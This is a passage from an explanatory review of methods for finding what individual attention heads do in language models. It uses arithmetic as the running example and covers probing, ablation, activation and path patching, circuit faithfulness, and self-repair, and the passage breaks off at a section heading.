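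A high probe score is weak grounds for calling something a math head. The probe predicts the type of question from the head's outputs at the important words in the model's own answer. Answers to math questions are often numbers, so a head whose output only reflects that the model is writing a number could score very well. Each probe also received the average output of all the heads in the layer, so a head with nothing useful in its own output could still score well because of the others.

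Jiang and colleagues also scaled the top 10% of heads for each function down to a thousandth of their normal contribution and compared the effect with that of scaling down the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score on math subquestions was about 66% with random heads suppressed and zero with the math heads suppressed. Suppressing the inference or decision-making heads also reduced the scores for those functions to almost zero in that model, so part of the effect may be a general breakdown. However, masking a function's own heads usually lowered its score more than masking the heads for another function.

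The test on Clevr-Math, a separate set of mathematical questions about images, had mixed results. Masking the math heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 94% to zero and InternVL3-8B's from 93% to 13%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 70% to 59%, while InternVL3-2B improved from 20% to 29%. Two Gemma models scored about 14% with or without the heads. These results don't support the paper's description of a significant drop across all models.

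*Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, ranks heads differently. The researchers trained one classifier on the outputs of all heads together and multiplied each head's output by the gradient of the classifier's score. This measures how much the classifier, which isn't part of the model, relies on each head. They also masked the selected heads and report larger performance losses on their own dataset than from masking random heads. On outside benchmarks they masked only the heads for spatial perception, so the math heads weren't tested there. Neither study included number copying as a control.

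### Comparing geometries, in models and in people

Representational similarity analysis compares which inputs a head represents similarly with which inputs another system represents similarly, without decoding anything. Suppose we record a head's output on sums that begin with 10, 12 and 200, and compute a dissimilarity for each pair of outputs, such as one minus their cosine similarity. If 10 and 12 give similar outputs and 200 gives a very different one, the table of dissimilarities will resemble a table of the numerical distances between 10, 12 and 200. The score is usually the rank correlation between the entries of the two tables.

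The second table can come from human brain recordings. Pinier and colleagues used EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp, from people who had solved the same AAABAAA-style patterns with pictures. They averaged the frontal signal for each of the eight patterns, which gave 28 pairs to compare, and scored every head in the 17 models by its resemblance to the human table. They also estimated how much inserting each head's output into a scrambled prompt would help the model reach the correct answer. Across heads, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, since 28 pairs from one group average make a crude target.

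Removing the most brain-like heads still lowered performance by up to 12.8 points more than removing random heads did, compared with 42.6 points more when heads were removed in order of their estimated effect. Brain-like geometry therefore has some relevance, but it is a poor way to find the heads that the answer depends on.

The same study more cleanly tests whether correlated heads depend on one another. "Repetition heads" attend to the symbols that recur. In Llama-3.1-70B, the more repetition-like a head's attention was, the better its outputs tended to group prompts by abstract pattern, regardless of language or answer format (correlation 0.45). The best repetition heads were in roughly the same layers as the "concept heads" whose outputs grouped the prompts most clearly, but slightly earlier on average. This suggests that repetition heads detect the repeats and concept heads build the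 pattern from them.

Pinier and colleagues tested this by zeroing the 130 most repetition-like heads and recording the concept heads in layer 34 and above. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but their measure of the concept representation rose from 0.401 to 0.427. This measure is how well a head's similarities on multiple-choice prompts match those on open-ended ones. A classifier trained to identify the pattern from the intact outputs still identified it correctly every time.

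One control used five sets of 25 random heads from the same range of layers, a number chosen to lower the correct answer's log-probability by about the same amount. The other used 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers.

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in concept measure |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 | +0.026 |
| 25 random heads, average of five sets | −3.8 | −0.017 |
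| 130 novelty heads | −15 | −0.060 |

The controls make the main finding more convincing because they show that the concept measure can fall when heads are removed. The classifier is less informative, since it stayed at 100% in every condition and couldn't have detected a small loss. The controls also make the repetition heads look less important. Removing the random sets caused losses of 0 to 8.5 points, so a loss of 5.5 points from removing more than five times as many heads is unremarkable. Removing 130 novelty heads from these layers caused a larger loss than removing 800 heads chosen from anywhere in the model, which suggests that a head's layer can matter more than what it attends to.

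### What attribution graphs hold fixed

An attribution graph combines many small attributions to show how a model reached one answer. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that researchers can often interpret, such as "a number ending in 8". Its links show how strongly each feature directly contributes to later ones. Researchers at Anthropic popularized these graphs in 2025. They compute the links by holding the attention weights fixed at their values from the run. A head's output is then a weighted sum of what is at the source tokens, so each feature's share is easy to calculate.

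This leaves out how the attention weights were computed. A graph for "226 − 68 =" could show information about 226 reaching the "=" sign without explaining why a head attended to 226 instead of 68. If an earlier head did nothing but mark 226 as the number to subtract from, so that L16H21 would attend to it, the graph would omit the earlier head's contribution entirely. For heads that mainly select the right operand, how the weights are computed is most of what we want to know.

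Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers also began attributing attention scores to features. Before the softmax, the score between two positions is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into terms that each pair one feature at the receiving position with one at the source. A large term might pair "an answer is due here" at the "=" sign with "first operand" at 226. But the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the others, so a full explanation also has to cover the tokens that received little weight. Like any other attribution, the result is a hypothesis about the model until someone changes one of those features and the attention shifts.

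### Why researchers still start by observing

Observation takes little compute because a single run is enough to record every head. Testing the heads of Llama-3-8B one at a time takes 1,024 altered runs for each prompt, and testing every pair would take more than half a million. Wang's screen left at most a few dozen heads for these slower tests.

Observation can also reveal patterns that no one was looking for. Pinier and colleagues found the repetition and novelty patterns by sorting heads into clusters, and Elhelo and Geva came across heads that map a day to a month and a month to a year. An experimenter who only removes heads and measures the effect on arithmetic scores would learn that some heads matter, but would not know what to test next.

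Adding gradients to a recorded run can approximate an intervention. Attribution patching predicts the effect of changing a head's output, without making the change, by multiplying the planned change by the gradient of the answer's probability. Pinier and colleagues compared these predictions with real patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The sizes of the effects correlated at 0.983, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.60, so attribution patching found the few heads with large effects but was much less reliable at ordering the thousands with small ones.

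## Testing a head by intervening on it

Researchers who intervene on a head must choose what replaces its output and which later parts of the model the change can influence. Both choices affect which heads appear to matter.

### Removing a head

An ablation compares two runs on the same prompt, one intact and one in which the researcher overwrites a head's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and used it to test all 144 heads of BERT, an early language model. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, usually chosen at random, and the researcher averages the damage over many such replacements.

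Zeroing a head's output, replacing it with an average, and replacing it with the output from another prompt all do more than remove information. Suppose, unrealistically, that a head conveys the first number of a sum by how far its output extends in one direction, with 2.26 standing for 226. Zeroing would change 2.26 to 0, the average over many sums might be 1.50, and the output on "300 − 17 =" would be 3.00. In all three cases, later layers receive a wrong number rather than no number. A fall in accuracy shows that the model used the head, but the size of the fall depends partly on the replacement.

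Zero may be a value the head never produces. A resampled output is always one the head produced on some prompt, and *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives this as the main argument for resampling. A mean depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over other arithmetic prompts keeps whatever they have in common, such as a signal that a number should come next, while an average over ordinary prose loses that signal. Some researchers instead train a constant replacement to do as little harm as possible, so that any remaining damage is less likely to come from the replacement itself.

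### Patching in either direction

Activation patching is resample ablation with a second prompt that the researcher chooses deliberately. It can run in two directions, which test different things.

The swap that Nikankin and colleagues used tests whether a head is necessary. It replaces the head's output in a run on "226 − 68 =" with its output from another problem. If the probability of 158 falls sharply, the answer depended on the head's original output. To test whether the head is sufficient, the researcher does the reverse, inserting its output on "226 − 68 =" into a run on another problem, such as "300 − 17 =", and checking whether 158 becomes the likely answer.

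A head can pass either test and fail the other. If two heads both copy 226 to the "=" sign, each may be sufficient without being necessary. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing one head of such a pair has little effect, while removing both has a large effect.

Operand-moving heads can have the opposite problem. Suppose one head carries the first number, 226, and another carries the second, 68. The model needs both to get 158, but inserting only the first head's output into "300 − 17 =" should produce 226 − 17 = 209. The probability of 158 doesn't rise, so the head fails the sufficiency test even though it copied its number correctly. Inserting the same output into "300 − 68 =" should produce 158, so the head passes.

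This problem affects the results of Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and divided additions into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each class, they took 1,000 pairs of different sums. They inserted head outputs from the first sum into a run on the second, one head at a time, and measured how much of the first answer's probability this restored.

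The influential heads were similar across sums whose operands had the same number of digits, but differed when one operand had a single digit. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between methods of adding. But each pair of sums generally differed in both operands, so a head that carries only one of them could restore little by itself. Their maps may therefore leave out some heads that move operands.

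They also suggest that head L0H0, together with a head in the last layer, identifies the task and writes the answer. The patching can't test whether the heads identify the task, because both prompts are additions in the same format, so the run that receives the patch already contains a signal meaning "this is an addition".

### Choosing the second prompt

Patching can detect a head only if the head's output differs between the two prompts. The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment measures, and Mueller and colleagues even say that it largely defines the task.

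The table uses three invented heads. One copies the first number to the end of any text, one does so only when the text calls for a calculation, and one carries the operator. The table shows which heads would affect the answer to "226 − 68 =" if a researcher replaced each head's output with the one it produces on various other prompts.

| Second prompt | What differs | Copies in any text | Copies only in calculations | Carries the operator |
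|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 nothing 68 = | Presence of a calculation | No | Yes | Yes |
| 300 − 17 = | Both numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 300 − 68 = | First number | Yes | Yes | No |
| 226 − 17 = | Second number | No | No | No |
| 226 + 68 = | Operator | No | No | Yes |

The top row follows the method of Zhang and colleagues, who replaced prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to". The number 42 comes before the changed word, so the residual stream at "42" is the same in both runs. A head that attends to 42 equally in both runs will copy the same information, so swapping its outputs will have no effect. The test would therefore miss this head even if the model couldn't add without it.

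If a head that copies 42 has a large effect in this test, its attention must have changed when "plus" became "nothing", or it must also carry something from elsewhere in the prompt. That is some evidence that the head responds to the calculation, but it isn't conclusive, because "42 nothing 34" is also strange English and the head could be responding to that.

Replacing the prompt with another arithmetic problem keeps the format and the need to calculate, so it isolates heads that carry the particular operands, or the operator if that changes too. Changing only one operand narrows the test to heads that carry that operand. It also lets the experimenter predict a specific answer after the patch, so it is the best of these tests for establishing what a head contributes.

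A small change to a prompt can alter more than the researcher intends. Mueller and colleagues provide seven alternatives for each sum in their dataset. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", the alternative that changes the last digit of the first number uses 24 and 64. This also removes the carry, because 7 + 4 produces one and 4 + 4 doesn't. Using 26 and 64 would have kept it.

In the same benchmark, one finding clearly depended on the second prompt. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. If part of the stream holds the carry, replacing that part in a run on "17 + 25" with the same part from a run on "30 + 47", which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. This kind of swap appeared to work at the last position in the middle layers when the paired sums differed only in the carry.

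In those pairs, however, the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so moving a finished tens digit would have produced the same result as moving a carry. When Mueller and colleagues used random pairs of sums, in which the two don't always change together, the swaps failed completely. They concluded that they had probably found the tens digit rather than the carry.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

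A head can affect the answer both directly and through later components, so researchers distinguish three effects. The total effect is the change in the answer's score when a researcher replaces the head's output and recomputes everything after it. The direct effect is the change when all other heads and MLPs keep their original outputs, so only the head's own contribution to the logits differs. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

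In an invented example, suppose that on "226 − 68 =" a model's logit for the correct answer, 158, is 6.0 higher than its logit for 232, the answer to "300 − 68 =". We replace one head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second.

| What may recompute after the swap | Lead of 158 over 232 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.8 | −0.2 (direct effect) |
| MLPs only | 2.6 | −3.4 |
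| All later heads and MLPs | 2.0 | −4.0 (total effect) |

The indirect effect, which is the total effect minus the direct effect, is −3.8. Most of it runs through the MLPs, as we'd expect for a head that moves operands. For one that writes the answer, the direct effect would be close to the total. Calculating the indirect effect by subtraction is only a convention, since the routes interact and their separate effects need not add up to the total.

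Some papers, including one by Mueller and colleagues, use "indirect effect" to mean the entire change in the score caused by replacing a component's activation, which is the total effect as defined here. This usage comes from the statistics of mediation, where the cause is the change of prompt and the head is one route by which it affects the answer.

Path patching separates the routes. A researcher picks a sender, such as a head, and a receiver, such as a later head or the final logits. The procedure is as follows:

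1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the second prompt and store the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from step 2, holding the components on unwanted routes at their values from step 1.
4. Measure the change at the receiver.

The result depends on which components the researcher holds fixed, and Zhang and colleagues give two different descriptions of what they fixed. In their pseudocode, they fix every other component, which would measure the direct effect. In their appendix, they fix only the other heads and let the MLPs recompute, as in the middle row of the table. The appendix description fits their results better, because they report large effects for heads that attend to operands, and such heads should mostly act through MLPs.

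With the other heads fixed, a change at one position can't spread to another, so it is enough to patch each head at the last position. However, this test can't detect an early head that prepares an operand for a later head to copy. Sun and colleagues let everything downstream recompute and found influential heads in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b. Zhang and colleagues found almost no influential heads before layer 11 in Llama-2, which may be partly due to the difference in method.

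### The key heads of Llama-2

Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 addition prompts from 36 templates. Some were bare equations, and others were questions or short stories, such as "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", which the model should continue with 8. The Llama-2 models gave the right answer an average probability of 82%, and the researchers kept only the prompts that the models answered correctly. They built similar sets for subtraction, multiplication and division.

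They then patched every head in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, one at a time, using second prompts without a calculation. A head's score was the average relative change in the correct answer's logit:

$$s_h = \text{average of } \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{original}}}$$

A head counted as a key head if patching it lowered the logit by more than 5%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, patching L12H22 lowered it by 14.0%. Fewer than 5% of all heads were key heads, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Addition and subtraction had almost the same key heads, while multiplication and division had more.

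These results suggest that the intervention has an effect, though the score is a poor measure of its size. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if a patch lowered every logit equally, the score would show damage even though the model was just as likely to give the right answer.

The knock-out experiment avoids this weakness by measuring accuracy. Zhang and colleagues replaced the key heads' outputs with their averages over the prompts without a calculation, starting with the highest-scoring heads, and accuracy fell by about 70%. Knocking out the same number of randomly chosen heads changed accuracy by no more than about 2%. This is much better evidence that the model depends on these heads as a group. The comparison would be stronger if the random heads had come from the same layers, since most of a model's 1,024 heads lie outside layers 12 to 17.

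The intervention also hurt performance on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to find the heads. On SVAMP, a public set of short word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%, a relative loss of 66%. The model also failed on examples with longer numbers and decimals. These results make the intervention effect more convincing because it isn't limited to the 36 templates.

They ran a separate search on GSM8K, the harder set of school maths problems. Here the second prompt changed the question, for instance from "Calculate the number of gigabytes still available" to "Describe the location of gigabytes still available". Six of the ten highest-scoring heads were also in the top ten for simple sums. This is how accuracy changed when the researchers removed different groups:

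| Heads removed | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Six heads found in both searches | −56% | −52% |
| Four heads found only with GSM8K | −2% | −26% |

The four heads barely mattered on simple sums but did matter in the other setting, so a test on simple sums alone would have missed their effect. They attend mainly to words and punctuation. L19H6, for example, attends to "GB" in the gigabytes problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they help with reading the problem. The result applies to the group, so we don't know how much each head contributes.

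The main evidence that the key heads contribute specifically to arithmetic is a control on the humanities questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing the key heads lowered the model's score from 42.9% to 42.6%. This small drop rules out a general breakdown, but humanities questions seldom involve numbers, so the control has the same gap as general benchmarks and web text.

Zhang and colleagues assigned the heads' functions from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 prompts. L12H22 and L13H11 attend mostly to the operands, and L11H8 and L14H2 attend mostly to operators, including words such as "plus" and "times". This evidence is correlational, and patching each head with one operand changed would have better tested its mechanistic role. The attention patterns also don't explain how the model tracks the order of the operands, which it needs for subtraction, since L13H11 attends to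 both.

They traced the MLPs in a similar way, by comparing each MLP's contribution with the output vectors for different numbers. On "4 + 3 =", the closest matches were 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 at layers 20 and 21, and finally 7 at several layers from 22 onwards. An observer can read these numbers from the MLPs, but that doesn't show that the model calculates in those steps.

Finally, they trained only the 32 highest-scoring heads of the 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of maths problems. The table compares the accuracy of this version with one in which all the parameters were trained.

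| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | AddSub | SVAMP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6% | 30.5% | 34.7% | 46.0% |
| All parameters trained | 24.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% | 40.5% |
| 32 heads trained | 27.4% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 46.4% |

Training the 32 heads worked about as well for maths and avoided the loss on MMLU. This result is useful for efficient training, but it doesn't directly support any of the five claims about what heads do in the original model, because training can give a head a new function. Training so few parameters might also protect the model's other abilities whichever heads the researchers pick. They varied the number of heads from 8 to 64, and the GSM8K score stayed between 25.4% and 27.4%, but their published comparisons don't include 32 random heads.

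### Scoring a whole circuit

The knock-out experiment removes the important heads and keeps the rest. Faithfulness measures the reverse, by keeping a proposed circuit and ablating everything else:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

Here $c$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. $NL$ is a normalized logit, a score for how strongly each version favors the correct answer, averaged over prompts. $F$ is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated one.

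Mueller and colleagues use the same formula with a different score, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. The formula can then give 0.5 for a circuit that doesn't favor the correct answer. Suppose the difference is 8 in the whole model. When every component takes its value from the second prompt, the model gives the second prompt's answer, so the difference might be −8. A circuit that gives the two answers equal logits then gets (0 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.5.

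Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, explain that a score above 1 means the circuit outperforms the whole model, and a score below 0 means it does worse than the corrupted run. A score above 1 can occur when the circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer. If the whole model barely outperforms the fully ablated one, the denominator is tiny and small changes produce huge scores.

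The choice of second prompt affects this test too. If the components outside the circuit take their values from another addition, they still supply what additions have in common, such as the format and the operator, so the circuit only has to supply what is specific to this sum. A circuit could score close to 1 with that prompt and still be unable to add when the other components take their values from ordinary prose.

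Kisako and colleagues used faithfulness and the overlap between circuits to compare tasks in five models. The models used different circuits to solve "2 * 1 + 3" and to spell it out in words, but similar circuits for calculations written in digits and in words. The task seems to matter more than the form of the input. These circuits consist of connections between components, so the same head can belong to two circuits that share few connections.

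### How circuit-finding methods compare on arithmetic

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well different methods find circuits. Its arithmetic task has about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits, in six phrasings. Llama-3.1-8B answers 96% of the additions and 88% of the subtractions correctly. It is the only model the benchmark uses for circuits on this task, because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits and GPT-2 can hardly do the arithmetic. The second prompt in each comparison is the same kind of problem with random operands.

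Each method ranks components or connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, starting with 0.1% of the connections. The performance score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better. The distance score is the area between that curve and 1, where 0 is best. These are the results for arithmetic:

| Method | Performance | Distance |
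|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of connections, mean replacement | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching of connections, second prompt | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| *Information Flow Routes* | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Integrated gradients make attribution patching more accurate by averaging the gradient at several points (here, five) between the two prompts' activations. Actually patching every connection would be more exact but was too slow for a model of this size.

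Plain attribution patching gets a nearly perfect distance score but a mediocre performance score because the benchmark builds a different circuit for each. The distance circuit uses the connections with the largest estimated effects in either direction. The performance circuit uses those with the highest positive estimates, so sign errors hurt the performance score more.

The benchmark counts a component as if it included all of its outgoing connections, so circuits built from whole components reach the size limit quickly. Their poor results therefore don't mean that heads are unimportant for arithmetic. *Information Flow Routes*, which uses only observations of an undisturbed run, does surprisingly well on arithmetic. But in the same model, its performance score is only 0.09 on a task about identifying people in a sentence, which is worse than random.

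A distance of 0.00 is also weak evidence about very small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of the area, so even if they recovered nothing, they would add less than 0.01 to the distance. Researchers who want a short list of heads need to know the faithfulness at that size.

This task leaves little room for improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. One entry discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data, and controlled the mix of helpful and harmful connections. On arithmetic, it scored 1.04 for performance, compared with 0.99 for the best earlier method, and 0.01 for distance, compared with 0.00.

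## How a head ablation can mislead

Juli Huang audited an existing program for ablating attention heads and found that it didn't ablate individual heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the same paper that ranks claims about heads from correlation to mechanistic role, shows how the results changed after Huang corrected the program and added further checks. The main experiments use GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads (12 layers of 12).

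### Removing the wrong thing

The faulty program zeroed a head-sized slice after the layer's output matrix had mixed the heads, while the corrected version zeroes the slice before the mixing. Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words and repeats the first three, as in "river lamp green stone. river lamp green", and the model should add "stone". Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads both ways on 100 prompts and measured how much the correct word's log-probability fell. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists did not overlap either.

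An automated test catches this error with almost no effort. Huang's tests zero one head in a tiny model, then confirm that only that head's slice of the matrix's input changed and that the original output returns once the ablation is removed.

An ablation that has no effect needs a similar test, since a bug might have left the head untouched. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The study scored how well the model's attention predicted the effects of suppressing a gene, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Zeroing the 50 heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation barely changed the score, from 0.704 to 0.701, while zeroing 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. Kendiukhov also confirmed that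 the ablations had altered the model's internal activations, so a bug is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can do this check with activations from runs they are already making.

### Scores with no room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of 200 sums such as "Q: 7+5=", so its accuracy on sums can't fall, whichever heads a researcher removes. Accuracy near 100% can also hide damage. If the probability of the correct word drops from 0.95 to 0.60, that word is still the model's first choice and accuracy stays the same.

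Log-probability can still fall in both cases, and measuring it requires no extra runs. Huang's figures imply that removing the five heads most important for copying, one at a time, lowered log-probability on the sums by an average of 0.27 nats, a drop that accuracy couldn't have shown.

Finding arithmetic heads requires a model that can add, so GPT-2 isn't a good choice even with a more sensitive score. A further drop in that score might only mean that the model has become less likely to write a number at all.

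### Picking the top few heads

Suppose no head in Llama-3-8B had any real effect on a task, but noise gave the 1,024 measured effects a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The largest measured effect would still be about 0.065 nats, and about 50 heads would pass a 5% significance test. Measuring the chosen heads again on new prompts shows which ones were selected because of noise.

Huang chose five heads using 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, from removing heads chosen this way one at a time on the new prompts. Specificity is the increase on copying minus the increase on sums.

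| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Cost, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Cost, other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In both models, ablating the selected heads harmed copying more than ablating any of 1,000 random groups of five heads or any of 1,000 groups from the same layers. The layer-matched groups are the fairer comparison, because four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to all later layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was also very stable between the two halves of the data (correlation 0.974). These results are strong evidence that the selected heads affect copying.

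The evidence that these heads affect copying in particular is much weaker. In GPT-2, about 8% of the random groups were at least as specific as the selected group. Huang committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting it whatever the result. In that run, specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The specificity did hold in DistilGPT2, but that model also gets every sum wrong, so its heads are specific to copying only relative to a task it can't do.

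This is a single-author study of two small, closely related models, using one kind of ablation and one split of the prompts. Arithmetic was only the control, so the study identifies no arithmetic heads, and its checks are more useful here than its findings about particular heads.

The checks also take little compute. The GPT-2 experiment took 199 seconds on an Apple processor without a GPU. Huang built the 2,000 control groups by averaging existing single-head results, so they needed no extra runs. On Llama-3-8B, the same shortcut would require measuring all 1,024 heads on the held-out prompts as well as on the first set. The shortcut wouldn't work for heads removed together, because each control group would need its own run.

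### Later components that make up for the loss

If removing a head has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the head is irrelevant, because later parts of the model may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes an early example in GPT-2 small. When the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three heads called name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy the name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name instead.

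In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three name movers reduced this difference only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who saw only the drop of 0.28 would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

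Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, is the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and it was so erratic that, for a single head, it could fall far short of the lost contribution on one token and exceed it on another.

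Part of the self-repair after an ablation comes from the normalization before the logits, not from other heads or MLPs. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization magnifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Zeroing a head can shrink the stream so much that the correct logit rises, even though the head was helping.

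Other repair comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the answer the model is about to predict, such as L10H7 and L11H10 in the task with Mary and John. Without the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that attention layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

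Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that removing a component does not switch on a backup. In four models that judged statements true or false, they changed the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict in steps instead of deleting them. For 68 of 81 later units, such as single neurons, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the size of the step. The contribution of a backup that activates only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task also responded roughly linearly. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit a gradual response fairly well, although they describe the backups as dormant. These heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and contributed more with each name mover removed.

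Self-repair also seems to weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models of different sizes on the name task after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. If arithmetic behaves similarly, self-repair should hide less of a head's effect in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters than in GPT-2, but none of these studies measured it on arithmetic. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for L9H9 grew with more fine-tuning on the name task, so an ablation result for an original model may not apply to its fine-tuned version.

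A researcher can check a head that writes to the output by comparing its total effect with its direct effect. Computing the direct effect takes one dot product from a recorded run, so this adds almost no compute to the ablation. The comparison won't work for an operand-moving head like L16H21, whose direct effect may be close to zero anyway, so a researcher has to remove the possible substitutes along with the head.

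### Removing heads one at a time or together

According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues found that most of BERT's heads contributed very little when tested individually. Ablating one head at a time can't distinguish heads that do nothing useful from heads that have a duplicate elsewhere.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows that a model can keep much of an ability after losing the most obvious heads behind it. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of having seen the sequence before. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of that benefit.

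Fair controls are hard to find for groups of that size. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, and the group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a layer-matched control had to share some heads with the group. The one used shared 222, and ablating it removed 90.5% of the benefit. Ablating a control of the same size drawn entirely from the remaining heads removed 2.9%, but that control couldn't match the group's layers.

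Gong and colleagues start from heads already known to matter, so they don't have to test every pair. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads also removed, and rank the remaining heads by how much the effect grows. On the name task, this method ranked a documented backup head above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation.

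For L16H21 in Llama-3-8B, the method would take 2,048 runs per prompt, two for each of the other 1,023 heads and two for reference. It could reveal a head that fetches the first number only when L16H21 is missing. But it depends on starting from the right heads. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% figure fell to about 40%. Across a wider set of tests, the correlation between the method's ranking and the measured repair averaged only 0.12.

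Another approach is to remove most of the heads at once, so that few are left to compensate. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75% of the heads at a time. It found that fewer heads were enough to account for the model's behavior when more than half of all heads were removed at once than when smaller shares were removed.

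Compensation may also depend on the prompts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6% on familiar kinds of strings. On a new kind, it often changed a lot, sometimes for the better, and the effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backups may compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. A head that seems unnecessary on two-digit sums should therefore be tested again on longer numbers or word problems, which requires another full set of runs.

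### Damage from the replacement

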